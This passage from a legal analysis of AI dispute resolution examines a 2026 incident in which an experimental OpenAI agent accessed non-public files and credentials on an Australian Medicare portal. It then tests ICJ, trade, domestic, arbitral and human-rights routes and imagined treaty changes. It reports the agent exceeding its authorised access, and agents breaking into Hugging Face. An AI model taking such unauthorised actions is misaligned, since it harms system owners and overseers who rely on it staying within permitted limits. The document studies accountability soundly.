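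States might not use a specialised body even if they create one. The ICJ set up a chamber of seven judges for environmental disputes in 1993. Both sides had to agree to use it, and in thirteen years no state brought a case there, so the Court stopped electing its members in 2006. During that time, states took environmental disputes to the full Court or to other tribunals instead. Even the Seabed Disputes Chamber, whose jurisdiction is compulsory, heard no claim from a company in its first 25 years.

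Governments could therefore begin with an existing court or arbitral institution, which would be cheaper than creating a permanent AI tribunal. An AI treaty could name that body, provide a list of technical experts, set rules for secret evidence, and require each member to consent to jurisdiction over certain claims when it joins. A permanent tribunal would make more sense once there were enough cases to keep its judges busy. If governments created one before securing consent to its jurisdiction, it could go years without hearing a case because no respondent was willing to appear.

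## One 2026 incident taken through each available route

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal in June 2026. OpenAI has admitted the main facts, which makes the incident a useful test of access to dispute bodies. Doubt about what happened will seldom be the reason if Australia or its residents cannot get a hearing.

### The Medicare portal breach

The portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, provides totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme, mainly to researchers. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products and that it did not plan to release. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).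 The model was supposed to use published figures but also retrieved non-public files.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident for almost two months. It began checking older test runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament in November.

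Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September and criticised OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that its models had not been authorised to use the sites as they did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response was "not good enough".

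On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and accepted every recommendation of a government review, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The review contains 18 recommendations, but the government has not published it in full, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

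The damage appears to be small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened any patient's records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The information the agent took is now public. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (login details such as passwords or keys), but the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

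### Where each claim stops

| Claim | General authority | Referral right and standing | Consent to the case | Admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia against the United States at the ICJ | Yes | Yes, for an intrusion into its own portal | **No** | Doubtful until Australia makes a claim against the United States |
| Australia against the United States under their trade agreement | **No**, since the agreement has no relevant duty | Yes | Yes, in advance | Yes, after consultations |
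| Australia against OpenAI in an Australian court | Yes | Yes | Not required | Probably |
| Australia against OpenAI in arbitration | Whatever the two sides agree | Yes | **No**, unless OpenAI signs | Probably |
| Australian residents against Australia at the UN Human Rights Committee | Yes | **No**, on present evidence | Yes | No, until they have tried Australian courts |

No court has considered the incident. The treaty texts and declarations show that the United States has consented to trade panels but not, in general, to cases at the ICJ. The other entries are legal inferences.

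### Australia against the United States at the ICJ

Australia's current declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction has three exceptions (International Court of Justice, 2002). One concerns maritime boundaries and has no bearing on Medicare. Another excludes disputes that the parties have agreed to settle by some other method. The last excludes cases where the other state accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for that dispute, or less than 12 months before the claimant filed.

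The claim fails for lack of consent, because the United States has had no declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since 1986. If a future American government made one, the 12-month exception in Australia's declaration would probably require Australia to wait a year before suing. The two governments could avoid the wait by signing a special agreement to submit the dispute to the Court.

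The most relevant treaty, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, also does not help. Australia and the United States are both parties to it, and it requires them to make unauthorised access to computers a crime. But its dispute article allows arbitration or a case before the ICJ only if both states agree.

Australia would also have to show that it has a dispute with the United States. Albanese directed his public complaints at OpenAI, and a letter to Sam Altman, its chief executive, would not create a dispute between governments. Australia could solve this by sending the United States a diplomatic note accusing it of failing to supervise the company. Fortune (2026) reported that American law did not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents, which would help Australia argue that the United States had not exercised due diligence. The United States could answer that it had no reason to know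 in June about an intrusion that OpenAI itself found only in August.

If Australia agreed to arbitrate with OpenAI, that would probably not stop it from suing the United States later. An earlier Australian declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction made an exception for disputes that the parties had agreed to settle another way, as quoted in the headnote to *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992). In that case, Australia argued that it had made such an agreement with Nauru's local leaders before Nauru became independent. The judges rejected the argument because the declaration dealt only with disputes between states. The same reasoning would probably apply to an agreement with OpenAI, which is not a state either.

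### The Australia–US trade agreement

The Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement, in force since 2005, provides the consent that the ICJ case lacks. Under Chapter 21, the complaining government first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can take the matter to a joint committee of officials and then to a panel of three, and the other government cannot refuse. If the panel finds a breach and the loser does not correct it, the winner can demand compensation or suspend trade benefits. The loser can offer an annual payment instead.

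But the panel can rule only on breaches of the trade agreement, and a claim about the Medicare portal would fail because the agreement contains no relevant obligation. It has chapters on services, telecommunications and electronic commerce, but none requires a government to prevent its companies from entering the other country's networks. The electronic commerce chapter mostly covers customs duties, equal treatment of digital products, electronic signatures and consumer protection.

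Australia could also argue that it lost a benefit it reasonably expected. For some chapters, including those on goods and services, the agreement allows this complaint even if the other government broke no rule. The loss must still result from a measure taken by that government, and an agent that OpenAI was testing is not an American government measure. Free use of a health statistics portal is also hard to describe as a trade benefit.

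### Australia against OpenAI

An Australian court does not need OpenAI's consent to hear a claim against it. Australian court rules generally let a claimant serve papers on a foreign company over a wrong that caused damage in Australia. OpenAI could ask the judges to leave the case to American courts, but they would be hard to persuade because the affected portal belongs to the Australian government.

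This claim could therefore get a hearing, though it might not be worth bringing. Australia would have to show that the intrusion was an existing civil wrong, such as negligence or breach of confidence, and prove a loss. Because the information had little commercial value, Australia's best claim would be for the extra cost of investigating the incident and securing the portal, much as Canada claimed its extra costs after Cosmos 954.

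Australia could also sue in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a person or government body claim for unauthorised access that caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year, including the cost of investigating. A claimant has two years to sue from the act or from discovering the damage. OpenAI has conceded that the access was unauthorised. But the statute covers only intentional access, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its models did. A court would have to decide whether a company intends the steps an agent takes to complete a task the company gave it.

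Criminal law raises the same problem. In September the Australian government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By November the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on HeadTopics, a news aggregator. HeadTopics also reports that the agent broke no current law, but the Associated Press report on ABC News says this is unclear. The review suggests a possible new offence of failing to prevent an AI system's misconduct, which could reduce the need to prove what the company intended.

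Where Australia wins also affects what it can collect. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for damages but generally not foreign fines. If the new regulator fined OpenAI, it might therefore have to recover the money from the company's assets in Australia.

Arbitration requires both sides' consent, and OpenAI has not given it. It might agree to arbitrate one narrow question, such as how much of the investigation's cost it should repay, since it wants to restore trust and avoid a public trial. The government has less reason to accept, because a private hearing over a small sum would cost money and give Australians little new information about the breach.

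### People whose data might have been exposed

Australians have no regional human rights court, but since 1991 they have been able to complain about their government to the UN Human Rights Committee. A patient could argue that Australia violated her right to privacy by leaving the portal insecure. The committee's findings are not legally binding. The committee could not hear the same complaint against the United States, which has not accepted the procedure, or against OpenAI, which is not a state.

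She would struggle to establish standing, because the portal held no individual medical records and she cannot show that the agent saw anything about her. A staff member whose password was among the credentials would have a better argument, but OpenAI has not said publicly whose they were.

Either of them would also have to try the Australian courts first. Since June 2025, people in Australia have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but they must prove that it was intentional or reckless. OpenAI's intention would therefore be at issue, as it is under the American statute.

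### Four changes to an imagined treaty

Suppose Australia and the United States had joined an AI treaty before June 2026. The treaty requires each member to make its developers prevent unauthorised intrusions and report any that occur to the affected government within 15 days. It also creates a tribunal where only states can bring or answer claims, and members accept the tribunal's jurisdiction separately from the treaty. Australia has accepted it but the United States has not, so Australia has a clear rule to rely on but cannot sue. Each change below starts from this version and does not carry over to the next.

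#### Both states consent by joining

Australia could now sue the United States, and the late report would be its easiest complaint. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Australia would not have to prove how much the delay had harmed it, because the treaty would give it a right to a report.

The United States would object that it could not pass on information it did not have. The treaty would have to specify whether the 15 days start when the developer learns of an incident or when its government does. If they start when the government learns, a state could avoid liability by not asking. If they start when the developer learns, a state would be liable even when the developer hid the incident from regulators.

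If Australia won, it might get a declaration that the United States had broken the treaty and an order for the United States to introduce a reporting rule, but little money. The United States might comply, or it might leave the treaty, as it has left others after being sued.

#### Developers consent through a licence

Albanese says Australia's planned standards will apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. He has not proposed making those companies accept an international tribunal's jurisdiction, but the legislation could make this a condition of operating in Australia. If OpenAI consented, and a treaty were amended to let the tribunal hear claims against developers, Australia could sue the company directly without involving the United States.

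The licence clause would need careful wording. Norland's covered "a serious incident involving a licensed system", which might exclude the Medicare breach. OpenAI never offered the experimental model to customers, so nobody would have licensed it, and the company could cite Marles's description of the impact to argue that the incident was not serious. A better clause might read: "The licensee accepts the Tribunal's authority over unauthorised access to any computer in Australia by a system that it or an affiliated company trains, tests or operates, wherever that system runs."

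OpenAI could object that Australia was using a sales licence to regulate laboratories in California. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. That is a much smaller commitment than letting a tribunal award damages.

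The licence could also lead to another case under the trade agreement, this time against Australia. OpenAI could not file it, because the agreement does not let investors sue governments, but the United States could. Most of the companies affected by the standards would probably be American, so the United States might argue that the licence discriminated against American services in practice. The panel would have authority over that complaint, and Australia has already consented to such cases. Australia would then have to rely on the agreement's exceptions, such as those for public safety and privacy.

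#### Affected people can file

Under this change, Australians could bring claims against Australia, the only one of the two states that has accepted the tribunal. The change would probably not produce a successful claim over the Medicare breach, because claimants would still have to be victims, and nobody has shown that the agent opened a file about an identifiable person.

Claimants could respond that they cannot know what the agent accessed while OpenAI holds the logs and the government withholds the full review. The discrepancy over credentials would support a request for disclosure. But if the tribunal ordered disclosure for anyone who suspected exposure, every Medicare patient could ask for it. As a compromise, a patients' association could bring a single request, and judges or an independent expert could examine the records in private.

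Direct access would matter far more after a breach of medical records. In 2022, criminals stole data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer. With that many claimants, a tribunal would need a test case or fixed payments, and the respondent would object that fixed payments compensate people who lost nothing.

#### A technical secretariat can refer a case

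A secretariat could ask the United States why OpenAI had reported late, even if Australia preferred not to confront an ally. But the secretariat could not take the United States to the tribunal, because the tribunal would still need US consent to hear a referral. It could only publish its questions and findings or send them to the other members. Since the breach caused little measurable loss, a public finding might give Australia most of what it could win in a case.

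The secretariat could act only if it knew about the incident. Kwon agreed at the October hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The EU's AI Act already has the kind of reporting rule a secretariat would need. It gives developers of the most powerful models up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most serious. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a separate incident involving a German wiki.

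Developers would object that a secretariat relying on their reports would mostly refer companies that had been honest. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, and a treaty could do the same. But the treaty should not protect them from paying for the damage. Otherwise, a company could injure someone and avoid liability by reporting it promptly.

Australia might object too, because a secretariat that examined the incident could also ask why Services Australia never detected the intrusion and took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's message.

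### Secret breaches and very large harms

OpenAI found this intrusion, reported it and apologised, so the Medicare case cannot show how any of these routes would work against a respondent that hides what it did. If a state's intelligence service used an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry's systems, it would have no reason to report the intrusion. The other government would first have to notice it and then trace it to that state. Even if the accused state had consented in advance to the tribunal's jurisdiction, the other government would still need evidence, and the treaty might exclude intelligence work. Incidents that become public may also give too favourable a picture of developers, because a company that never checks its logs won't discover incidents to report.

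The case also involves two allies and a company that wants to do business in Australia. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney even though no international body could have summoned him. A developer with no Australian customers might have ignored the inquiry.

A court could nearly repair the harm in the Medicare case by making OpenAI pay for the investigation. If an agent disabled hospitals across a country and patients died, a court could not come close to repairing the harm. The compensation might exceed everything the developer owned, and the victims would have needed an order within hours to stop the agent. The Medicare case offers no evidence on whether a tribunal could act that fast, because Australia learned of the intrusion 12 weeks after it happened.
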